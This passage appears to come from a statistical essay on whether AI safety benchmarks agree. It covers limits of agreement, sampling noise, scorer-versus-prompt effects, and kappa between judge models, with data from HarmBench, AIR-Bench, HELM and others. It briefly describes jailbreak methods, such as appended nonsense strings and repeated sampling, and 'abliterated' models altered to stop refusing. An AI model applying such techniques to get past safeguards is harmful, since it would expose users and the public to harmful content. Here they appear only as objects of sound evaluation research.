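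Suppose a regulator passes any model with an attack success rate of at most 25%. Three models pass on A and five on B, because models 4 and 5 score 30% and 40% on A but 16% and 19% on B. A regulator who knew about the doubling could easily correct this by setting the pass mark on B at 12%, and the same models would then pass on both benchmarks.

Across the eight models tested on both OR-Bench and FalseReject-Test, over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.92, but the limits of agreement run from 2.4 to 66.5 points higher on FalseReject-Test. Taking logs doesn't help much, since the FalseReject-Test rate could still be anywhere from 3 to 29 times the OR-Bench rate. For XSTest and PHTest, whose average rates are only two points apart, the limits are −22.5 and 18.7 points.

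### Floors, ceilings and zeros

The mean of two percentages limits how much they can differ. If the mean is M, the largest possible difference is 2M when M is below 50 and 2(100 − M) when it is above. The points on a difference plot therefore fall inside a diamond that narrows as the mean approaches 0 or 100. If a model averages 5% on two benchmarks, its scores cannot differ by more than 10 points, so an upper limit of 48 is uninformative for that model. If several models score zero on one benchmark, their differences are twice their means, and the plot shows a steep trend caused by the floor at zero.

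Logs also can't be used when a score is zero. A common fix is to add a small constant to every count of successes, but the result can then depend heavily on the constant. If attacks succeed on 3 of 100 prompts on one benchmark and none of 100 on the other, adding half a success to each count gives a ratio of 7, while adding a tenth gives 31. Even when the score is zero on 100 prompts, the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

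Ratios also depend on whether a benchmark reports refusals or failures to refuse. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests on one test and 99% on another, the ratio of its refusal rates is 0.99, but the ratio of its failure rates (2% and 1%) is 2. Differences in percentage points are the same size either way and only change sign.

Random error also depends on the true rate. With 100 independent prompts, a score has a standard error of 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only 1.4 points if it is 2%. Statisticians sometimes analyse the arcsine of the square root of a rate, which has nearly constant sampling variance and is defined at 0%. However, few regulators would know what tolerance to set in those units.

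### How much of a difference is sampling noise

Two otherwise identical benchmarks can give the same model different attack success rates if each draws its own 100 prompts at random from the same large pool. The sampling variance of each score is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the model's true rate and n is the number of prompts. If the true rate is 30%, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 100 = 0.0021, so the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The difference between the two scores has twice the variance, so its standard error is 6.5 points. Even these benchmarks would therefore differ by up to 1.96 × 6.5 = 12.7 points in 95% of cases.

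To find out how much of the observed disagreement is noise, calculate

p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B

for each model, average the results, and subtract that average from the variance of the differences. If A and B in the invented example had 100 prompts each, the average noise would be 30.1 squared points. The observed variance is 215.7, so 185.6 would remain, and the limits would narrow slightly to −7.1 and 46.3. The corrected limits estimate how far the benchmarks would differ if both had unlimited prompts. The uncorrected limits describe the scores that people will actually see.

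The calculation also shows that the example data are artificially smooth. They vary around the fitted line with a variance of only about 2 squared percentage points, and two benchmarks would need roughly 1,400 prompts each to produce so little scatter.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't, because a benchmark may have several requests on each topic. If 100 prompts consist of ten topics with ten prompts each, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the sampling variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The two identical benchmarks could then differ by about 21 points instead of 12.7. Conversely, the formula subtracts too much when both benchmarks use the same prompts, because much of the noise then cancels in the difference.

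### Twenty-six small models

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small open models, from 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five safety suites. Four consist of harmful requests: SALAD-Bench, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AIR-Bench, whose 5,694 prompts are based on government regulations and company policies. The fifth, BBQ, is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A scorer labelled each response to the harmful requests as harmful, safe or ambiguous. The models' rankings varied a good deal between suites, and the researchers concluded that the suites are not directly comparable.

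The paper gives the share of harmful responses for every model on three of the suites, which is enough to calculate both correlations and limits of agreement. AIR-Bench and HarmBench allow the fairest comparison because GPT-4o scored both. Their Pearson correlation is 0.84 and their Spearman correlation 0.83, which many papers would report as good agreement. But the average share of harmful responses is 38% on AIR-Bench and 14% on HarmBench. The mean difference is 23.5 points, and the limits of agreement are −0.3 and 47.2 points.

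Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variance of the differences between models' scores on AIR-Bench (5,694 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts). If a regulator allowed at most 25% harmful responses, 11 of the 26 models would pass on AIR-Bench and 20 on HarmBench. Nine models would get different verdicts on the two benchmarks, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.36.

These scores, unlike those in the invented example, have no simple conversion. Subtracting the mean difference from the AIR-Bench scores would give nine models a negative rate. Dividing by a single ratio doesn't work either, because six models score 1% on HarmBench but from 7% to 30% on AIR-Bench. The limits of agreement calculated on the log scale correspond to ratios of 0.7 and 27. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 62% of the AIR-Bench prompts and 3% of the HarmBench prompts.

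That model's HarmBench score is low because the scorer marked 92% of its responses as ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous labels were more common when the output was less fluent or less relevant to the prompt. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with little ability to follow instructions, gave harmful responses to 1% of HarmBench prompts. That low score is mostly a sign of its limited ability, since 86% of its responses were ambiguous and only 13% were clearly safe.

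How one counts the ambiguous responses therefore matters a great deal. The first three rows below use the same prompts and responses. All differences are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Pearson | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench − HarmBench, ambiguous counted as safe | 0.84 | 23.5 | −0.3 to 47.2 |
| AIR-Bench − HarmBench, ambiguous counted as half harmful | 0.73 | 13.6 | −7.7 to 34.9 |
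| AIR-Bench − HarmBench, ambiguous counted as harmful | 0.80 | 3.6 | −24.4 to 31.5 |
| AIR-Bench − SALAD-Bench, ambiguous counted as safe | 0.30 | 13.9 | −27.2 to 55.0 |
| SALAD-Bench − HarmBench, ambiguous counted as safe | 0.37 | 9.5 | −20.0 to 39.0 |

Counting ambiguous responses as harmful removes most of the mean difference between AIR-Bench and HarmBench, but the limits of agreement end up slightly further apart. The two suites' scores are then similar on average across the small models but still differ for individual models. The correlation barely changes. SALAD-Bench is closer to HarmBench on average than AIR-Bench is, but much less correlated with it. This may be partly because SALAD-Bench used a different scorer, with cut-offs that the researchers set separately for each model.

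### Six larger models

HELM Safety is a standard set of safety tests from Stanford University. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, in which two language models score each response and the average runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores safer. The table shows results, as percentages, for six models current in late 2025. The first two columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and the third from its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

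| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 97 | 74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 99 | 71 |
| Grok-4 | 40 | 92 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 98 | 48 |

HarmBench has almost the same Spearman correlation with SimpleSafetyTests (0.93) as with AIR-Bench (0.94). But SimpleSafetyTests scores are on average 29.7 points higher than HarmBench scores, with limits of agreement of −11.5 and 70.8, while HarmBench and AIR-Bench scores differ on average by only 1.3 points, with limits of −11.1 and 8.5. Anyone choosing a substitute for HarmBench by rank correlation alone would have no reason to prefer AIR-Bench.

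SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 obviously harmful requests, and Kaiyom and colleagues included it as a lower bound. All six models score at least 92% on it, so most of the difference between a model's SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench scores is how far its HarmBench score falls below 100%. The Pearson correlation partly reflects this ceiling effect, at 0.79 for SimpleSafetyTests compared with 0.98 for AIR-Bench.

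HarmBench and AIR-Bench matched closely, but six models are too few to establish that they agree. The 95% confidence intervals for the limits extend as far as about −20 and 18 points. The match also didn't hold for the 26 small models, which looked 13.6 points safer on HarmBench than on AIR-Bench when ambiguous responses counted as half, as they do in HELM. Limits of agreement apply to the kind of model in the sample, so a safety team shouldn't apply limits from large models to small ones.

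Adding an attack to the same benchmark can also affect models very unevenly. Kaiyom and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on the HarmBench requests with and without GCG-T, which appends a nonsense string to each prompt. They report that scores fell by 25.9% on average. In percentage points, the mean drop is 19.1, with limits of agreement of −0.4 and 38.6. The drop was 8 points for GPT-4o mini and 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

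Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. HarmBench, as Mazeika and colleagues designed it, applies 16 kinds of attack to each harmful request and uses its own trained scorer. HELM normally sends the HarmBench requests unchanged and scores the responses differently.

### Difference plots elsewhere in language-model evaluation

No one appears to have published a difference plot comparing two safety benchmarks, but researchers do use these plots to compare language models' grades with people's grades.

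Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four language models mark 1,200 exam answers that three instructors had already marked independently. Gemini 3.0 Pro came closest to the instructors when it had their marking scheme. Its mean difference was only −0.014 marks because errors in both directions mostly cancelled out, but its average error, ignoring sign, was 0.10 marks on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25. The researchers had first compared the instructors with one another to find out how much agreement they could reasonably expect from a model.

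They regard a constant offset as a minor fault, because if a grader always scores 0.3 marks too low, a teacher can add 0.3 to every score. This is reasonable for two graders of the same answers but riskier for two safety benchmarks, because the offset may vary with the kind of model, as it did between the six large models and the 26 small ones.

The other examples come from tests of search engines, in which a judge decides how relevant a document is to a query. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human judges on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4 was more lenient by about 0.28, and the limits of agreement were −2.1 and 1.62. (The midpoint of those limits is −0.24, so the plot probably shows human minus model, with one of the numbers slightly off.) These limits cover most of the scale. Labels on this scale can also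 differ only by whole numbers, so the normal distribution fits the differences poorly. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's judgements could seriously distort search systems' absolute scores but had less effect on how the systems compared with each other.

In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) plotted, for each query, the difference between how well a model agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another. The mean difference was larger and the limits of agreement were wider among query-document pairs that formed clusters of many similar pairs than among the unusual pairs left over. Safety researchers could likewise draw a separate plot for each category of harm.

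The data for a proper study already exist. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, HELM's results for that test cover 81 models and include every individual response. The lab has a matching set of 81 models for HarmBench. A researcher could use the individual responses to measure the noise directly instead of relying on the formula for independent prompts. However, the lab marks both tests as saturated, so many of the models would score near the maximum.

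### Whether two benchmarks share a unit

A critic could object that all these differences are meaningless because the benchmarks' scores don't share a unit. Two flow meters both measure litres per minute, but a percentage point on HarmBench is one more harmful answer per hundred HarmBench requests, and a point on AIR-Bench refers to entirely different requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues provide good evidence for this view. In one study they examine, one jailbreaking method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. But the first method had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the second had a single try, so the two percentages measure different things. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. In another study, requests with no jailbreak had succeeded 31% of the time against a Llama 2 model. When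 Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times on a highly random setting and counted it as a success if any try worked, the rate was 83%, although they used a different scorer.

Some requests labelled "harmful" are also harmless. One set of 160 prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities.

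The objection is right about what the scores mean, but the differences can still be useful. Applying a 5% limit to any suitable test assumes that a percentage point means the same thing on every test. HELM Safety makes the same assumption when it averages the scores from its five benchmarks. If subtracting two scores is meaningless, averaging them seems meaningless too. Researchers can use limits of agreement to measure how much harm the assumption of a shared unit does in practice, even if they don't believe it.

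When no one intends to use the scores interchangeably, Bland and Altman's prediction interval is the better tool, and it needs no shared unit. In the invented example, a straight line predicts a model's score on B from its score on A to within about 3 points, so A could replace B after conversion. For the 26 small models, the 95% prediction interval for HarmBench is about 18 points either way, so a model with the average AIR-Bench score of 38% could score anywhere from 0% to 32% on HarmBench. Even with the best linear conversion, AIR-Bench is a poor substitute for HarmBench on small models, and the critic's objection doesn't apply to that result.

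### Who sets the tolerance

Bland and Altman could ask what difference in peak flow would change a patient's treatment, but safety evaluation has no comparable convention for deciding which differences matter. Shaik and colleagues point out that none of the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and China's interim rules for generative AI requires a particular benchmark. A regulator that doesn't name a benchmark has little reason to say how closely a substitute must match it.

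Whoever uses the score to make a decision should therefore set the tolerance, based on what that decision requires. If a developer delays a release whenever the attack success rate rises by more than 3 points, a new benchmark that can differ from the old one by 10 points would make the rule useless. A buyer who only wants to exclude models that comply with most harmful requests could accept a 10-point difference. The developer of a new benchmark is a poor choice to set the tolerance, because they may be tempted to make it wide so that the benchmark looks like a good replacement. Anyone who sets it after seeing the data faces a similar temptation.

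The tolerance also has to suit the level of the scores. An increase from 1% to 3% triples the number of harmful answers, while an increase from 51% to 53% makes little difference. For serious harms and very safe models, a tolerance set as a ratio makes more sense, if the benchmark has enough prompts to measure low rates.

The number of prompts limits how closely two benchmarks can be shown to agree. At a true rate of 30%, two otherwise identical benchmarks need about 645 independent prompts each for sampling noise to keep the difference between their measured rates within 5 percentage points in 95% of cases. Near a 5% pass mark, keeping the difference within 2 points takes about 900 prompts each, and within 1 point about 3,650. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts and HELM's version of HarmBench has 400, so comparing them could not establish agreement that close for individual models.

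## Five harm benchmarks with prompts and scorers exchanged

When two benchmarks give a model different scores, the cause may be the prompts, the scorer or both, and the scores alone don't show which. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two by giving 13 open models the prompts from five benchmarks and scoring the responses with all five benchmarks' scorers. This gives 25 combinations of prompts and scorer, 20 of which pair one benchmark's prompts with another's scorer.

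The benchmarks are HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI providers, so they appear to measure the same thing. Four of the models are ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three are "abliterated", meaning someone has altered them to stop them refusing, and six are versions that other developers have fine-tuned, some for finance and medicine.

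Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from variation in the model's answers. The researchers then converted the scores to safe or unsafe verdicts. On HEx-PHI's scale from 1 to 5, they counted 4 or higher as unsafe. This cutoff is a matter of judgement. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses a similar scale but counts 3 or higher as a failure.

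### The same answers under five scorers

The fourth column of the table gives each benchmark's average score with its own prompts and scorer. The last column gives the average unsafe rate when each scorer judged the responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

| Scorer | Judging model | What it looks for | Own prompts | ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Any ethical concern | 0.568 | 0.35 |
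| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Degree of compliance against policy | 2.508 (scale of 1 to 5) | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 0.201 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 0.211 | 0.45 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Some level of answer | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked nearly everything unsafe, whichever benchmark the prompts came from. Its scores don't distinguish between models, so the researchers left it out when ranking them. The prompts themselves are not unusually dangerous, since the other scorers gave unsafe rates between 0.12 and 0.45.

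JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT have almost the same average, each on its own prompts, but they are not interchangeable. On identical responses, the StrongREJECT scorer marked nearly four times as many answers unsafe as the JailbreakBench scorer did. The averages probably match because JailbreakBench's prompts draw out more harmful answers, which happens to offset its more demanding scorer.

HarmEval's average on its own prompts is 36 percentage points higher than StrongREJECT's, but its scorer was 10 points more lenient than StrongREJECT's on the ForbiddenQuestions responses. Much of HarmEval's high average must therefore come from its prompts, unless its scorer is much harsher on responses to those prompts than on other responses.

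Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that their design doesn't separate the effect of the judging model from the effects of its instructions, scale and threshold. The table makes this partly possible, because three of the scorers use GPT-4o-mini. Their unsafe rates for the same responses were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.45, so changing the other elements while keeping the model fixed moved the rate by up to 16 percentage points.

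### Whether scorers matter more than prompts

The standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate had a median of 0.155 when only the scorer changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. For a model with the median spread, the unsafe rates from two randomly chosen scorers would typically differ by about 22 percentage points, and those from two prompt sets by about 14.

The evidence that scorers matter more is weak. The scorer spread was the larger for only 8 of the 13 models, and a fair coin lands heads at least 8 times in 13 tosses 29% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the gaps gave p = 0.05, but it was one-sided, so it could only detect a larger effect of scorers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell themselves call the result suggestive.

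The design also slightly inflates the effect of prompts relative to that of scorers, because changing the prompts brings in new responses with their own random variation, while changing the scorer does not. This bias is small. At an unsafe rate of 30%, sampling noise would account for roughly a tenth of the variance between prompt sets.

The choice of scorers matters more. The spreads are so small that they almost certainly exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the standard deviation of the scorers' average rates is about 0.14 with the other four scorers and 0.32 with all five. One unusual scorer can more than double the spread, so the comparison describes only these benchmarks, not scorers and prompts in general.

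The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.090 for HEx-PHI, 0.139 for HarmEval and 0.142 for StrongREJECT. The researchers attribute this to its strict threshold, which may be right, but a scorer that rarely rates answers unsafe also has less room to vary. A scorer that passed every answer would have a standard deviation of zero.

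The scorers disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts (0.197) and least on StrongREJECT's and JailbreakBench's (0.107 and 0.108). The explanation here is more convincing. *SafeInfer* (2024), which introduced HarmEval, reports keeping only questions that an automatic tool rated as highly toxic in wording. A question can be offensive without having a clearly dangerous answer, and scorers then have to decide how to rate a mild reply. StrongREJECT's prompts are requests for specific facts, so it is easier to see whether the model supplied them.

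### Severity and interaction

A standard deviation of 0.155 between scorers could mean two quite different things. One scorer might be harsher than another on every model by the same amount, or it might be harsher on some models and more lenient on others. To tell these apart, write a score as a sum:

score = overall level + model effect + benchmark severity + interaction + noise

The overall level is the average across all models and benchmarks. The model effect is how far a model's own average is from that level, and the severity is how far a benchmark's average is from it. The interaction is how much more harshly or leniently a benchmark scores a particular model than its general severity predicts. Noise is whatever would change if someone ran the test again.

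If we subtract a model's score on benchmark B from its score on benchmark A, the overall level and the model effect cancel:

A − B = (severity of A − severity of B) + (interaction with A − interaction with B) + (noise in A − noise in B)

The severity gap is the same for every model, so it becomes the mean difference. Interaction and noise vary between models and determine how wide the limits of agreement are. Carstensen, Simpson and Gurrin (2008), in *Statistical Models for Assessing Agreement in Method Comparison Studies with Replicate Measurements*, derive the limits from these parts as

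s_A − s_B ± 1.96√(2τ² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

where s_A and s_B are the severities, τ² is the variance of the interaction, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the noise variances.

Correlation treats the same parts differently. It ignores severity completely. Interaction and noise do lower it, but only in proportion to how much the models differ. If v² is the variance of the model effects, the expected correlation is

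r = v² / √((v² + τ² + σ_A²)(v² + τ² + σ_B²))

Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and the noise on each benchmark has a standard deviation of 4 points. The limits of agreement are then 24.8 points either side of the mean difference, whichever models are in the sample. The correlation is 0.56 if the standard deviation of the model effects is 10 points and 0.92 if it is 30 points.

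The next table uses invented attack success rates, in percent, to show why the distinction matters. Benchmark A is 20 points more severe than B. The interaction column gives the number of points added to the model's score on A and subtracted from its score on B. The scores contain no noise.

| Model | A, severity only | B, severity only | Interaction | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
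| 1 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | −6 | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| 3 | 55 | 35 | 8 | 63 | 27 | 36 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | −4 | 66 | 54 | 12 |

When the benchmarks differ only in severity, subtracting 20 from each A score gives the B score exactly. When there is also an interaction, the same subtraction is off by up to 16 points, and the limits of agreement run from −4.8 to 44.8. The mean difference is still 20, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.76. The safest and least safe models keep their ranks, while models 2 and 3 swap.

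More prompts of the same kind would reduce noise but not interaction. *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual* (Bland and Altman, 2007) gives a medical example, in which two methods measured how well the heart pumps in 12 patients, three to seven times each. The variance of the differences between the methods was 0.98, of which 0.81 came from the methods disagreeing by different amounts in different patients and 0.17 from variation within a patient. Measuring each patient more times would have reduced only the 0.17.

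Separating interaction from noise normally takes repeated runs, because the noise can't be calculated from a single run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs for this reason. Khan and Hadfield-Menell generated each response only once, so the noise in their results can only be estimated roughly from the number of prompts.

Whether severity counts as an error depends on what the score is for. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains this using generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores among its sources. The coefficient suited to rankings leaves severity out, while the one suited to pass marks includes it. In simulated data where language models grade students' writing, a single rating had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for comparison with a fixed mark. Repeated ratings by the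 same model with the same instructions agreed much better, at about 0.93, because any interaction was the same each time.

The interaction between model and benchmark can explain more variance than the model itself. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of software that break up or check a model's work. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual outcomes, the model-by-benchmark interaction 1.9% and the model 1.5%. Most of the remainder was variation between individual responses, which largely averages out in a benchmark score. After averaging, the interaction made up about 59% of the variance that Gringras treated as random.

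Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work as finding that models' results barely carry over from one benchmark to another. The October 2026 version is less definite, with an estimated reliability of 0.25 for a model's combined score and a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The four benchmarks also cover social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and flattery, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on another. Interaction is more troubling among five benchmarks that are all meant to measure compliance with harmful requests.

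### Models that change places

To look for this kind of disagreement, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models, with 1 as the least safe, under each of the 20 combinations that leave out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Severity does not affect ranks, so changes in rank reflect only interaction and noise.

The models at the ends of the ranking hardly moved. Gemma-2-9B always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two of the abliterated models always ranked in the first four. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved much more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places. Meditron3, a medical model, and Llama-Finance-8B each moved across six.

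Some of this instability is unavoidable. The safest model can't rank any higher, and if several models in the middle have nearly equal scores, a difference of one or two points can reorder them. Ranks also can't show whether WiroAI-Finance's unsafe rate changed by 5 points relative to the others or by 50. But the three least stable models are all fine-tuned for a specialist subject, which suggests that close scores don't fully explain the instability.

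Two studies of medical models show how much the choice of benchmark can matter. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), fine-tuning made UltraMedical safer and Aloe less safe. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports the reverse. UltraMedical's rate of unsafe responses was 59.6 percentage points higher than that of the model it was built on, and Aloe's was 35.8 points lower. A fixed difference in severity between the benchmarks can't explain this, because it would cancel when one subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's. But the benchmarks may not account for all of the reversal, because the second study compared Aloe with the base version of Llama 3.1, and the two studies may have used different versions or starting points.

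A scorer can also make mistakes that affect only certain models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Some models trained to answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions replied to the harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a widely used scorer, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Subtracting a constant from all of Llama Guard's scores wouldn't correct this, because models that write normal sentences don't trigger the error.

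The fine-tuned models themselves may also be unstable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly even after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. On any benchmark, the score for one fine-tuned version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of another version.

### Differences by harm category

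Benchmarks can also agree about one kind of harm and disagree about another. For each of ten harm categories, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the average Spearman correlation between different benchmarks on that category, and compared it with the average correlation between that category and the others within the same benchmark. If the category label means something, the first average should be higher. Psychologists call this comparison a test of convergent and discriminant validity.

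| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
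| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four categories pass. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly fail, so the researchers recommend checking claims about them on at least two benchmarks. But the narrow passes and failures are too close to separate. Fraud passes by 0.03 and malware fails by 0.03, while a single Spearman correlation of 0.84 across 13 models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only a little, since every pair uses the same models.

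The results for privacy, political campaigning and hate are much clearer. Models' privacy rankings in one benchmark predict their privacy rankings in another less well than they predict rankings on a different harm, such as fraud, in the same benchmark.

Small prompt samples probably don't explain the gap. HEx-PHI has about 30 prompts per category and HarmEval about 50, so category scores are noisy. But fraud scores are noisy too, and they still correlate well across benchmarks. Privacy scores also correlate at 0.685 on average with the other categories in the same benchmark, which they could not do if they were mostly noise.

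A more likely explanation is that the benchmarks define these harms differently. The researchers read the prompts that divided the scorers most. Some were questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information, and scorers disagreed on whether a general explanation was harmful or only step-by-step instructions were. Others were about how a person might react to someone collecting their travel history without consent. On race and politics, models often refused but added an explanation, which a scorer that checks for any ethical concern might still mark as unsafe. The prompts themselves can be similarly ambiguous, as with the doubtful political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues identified.

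*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives some independent support. It analyses many models' answers to safety benchmarks and finds that three underlying factors account for 77% of the variance between models. One of them, "contextual harm", is distinct from how strictly a model refuses. If the privacy and political prompts partly measure contextual harm, a benchmark could correctly rank models differently on those prompts.

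An overall score can hide such disagreements. Suppose two benchmarks each have ten categories of equal size and give a model identical scores on nine of them, but its unsafe rate on privacy is 20% on one and 70% on the other. The overall scores differ by only 5 points. A company choosing a model to handle medical records would judge this one very differently depending on which benchmark it used, and would have no reason to suspect that from the overall scores.

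### What the score differences would add

Khan and Hadfield-Menell use "agree" to mean that benchmarks rank the models similarly on a category. Neither the 0.84 for fraud nor the 0.29 for privacy measures how far apart the scores are.

The researchers could answer this directly from their data. For any two scorers on the same prompts, the mean difference over the 13 models would estimate the severity gap, and the limits of agreement would show how much disagreement remains after subtracting it. In the published averages for the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the rates of the four usable scorers have a standard deviation of about 0.14, close to the 0.155 that the researchers report for the median model across prompt sets. This suggests that much of the disagreement between scorers may be a difference in severity, which a user can correct. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,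 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found something similar on AILuminate, where the choice of judging model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and its interaction with individual responses for 16.7%.

One could also use the differences to identify which scorer is responsible for an interaction. Carstensen and colleagues explain that with two methods, one can estimate only an average interaction variance for the pair. Three or more methods allow a separate variance for each, so the four usable scorers would be enough to find out whether one of them departs from the rest.

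*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports both kinds of result. A second language model regraded the stored answers of nine models, which made almost no practical difference to their scores. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.98, the mean difference was −0.02 percentage points, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points.

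Limits based on only 13 models would be rough, as the 95% confidence interval around each limit would extend about one standard deviation of the differences in either direction.

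## Scorers compared on the same responses

In safety evaluation, the nearest equivalent to the peak flow study is a comparison of two scorers on the same responses, as when Khan and Hadfield-Menell exchanged scorers between benchmarks. Other researchers have published counts of individual verdicts or compared scorers with people. These results help show whether two scorers flag the same responses and, separately, whether they give a model the same rate.

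### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, studied how models respond when one part of a harmful request is in another language. In their pilot, two scorers read the same 2,376 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. One scorer used Claude Haiku 5.5 and the other Qwen3.8 Flash. Each gave two verdicts per response: whether it was a refusal, and whether it gave useful help with the harmful act, which the researchers call unsafe compliance. These are the counts for unsafe compliance:

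| | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: unsafe | 147 | 5 | 152 |
| Claude: not unsafe | 266 | 1,958 | 2,224 |
| Total | 413 | 1,963 | 2,376 |

The raw agreement, or share of matching verdicts, is (147 + 1,958) / 2,376 = 0.886. Some verdicts would match even if the two scorers had nothing in common. The Claude scorer flagged 6.4% of the responses and the Qwen scorer 17.4%, so by chance both would flag 0.064 × 0.174 = 0.011 of them and both would pass 0.936 × 0.826 = 0.773. That makes 0.784 in total. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the scorers actually achieve:

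κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.886 − 0.784) / (1 − 0.784) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means that every verdict matches, and 0 means no more matches than chance would produce.

For refusal, the same two scorers had a kappa of 0.955. They disagreed on 49 responses, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other, so their refusal rates were almost the same. For unsafe compliance, the Qwen scorer alone flagged 266 responses and the other scorer alone flagged 5. Their totals were 413 and 152, so they had to disagree on at least 261 responses, which caps kappa at 0.49. The actual kappa was 0.471, close to that cap. The scorers therefore mostly agree on which responses are worst, but the Qwen scorer has a lower threshold for calling a response unsafe. This difference in threshold shows in the two unsafe compliance rates but not in kappa alone.

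### When almost every response is a refusal

Kappa can be low when raw agreement is very high. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) checked its scorer against a second one on samples of 120 responses. For Llama 2 7B, which refused nearly everything, one sample had a raw agreement of 0.925 but a kappa of only 0.434. Those figures imply that both scorers flagged 4 responses, both passed 107, one alone flagged 2, and the other alone flagged 7. The agreement expected by chance was already 0.868, so the scorers could exceed it by at most 0.132, and their nine disagreements removed more than half of that margin. For Vicuna 7B, where attacks succeeded far more often, one sample had a lower raw agreement (0.867) but a higher kappa (0.588).

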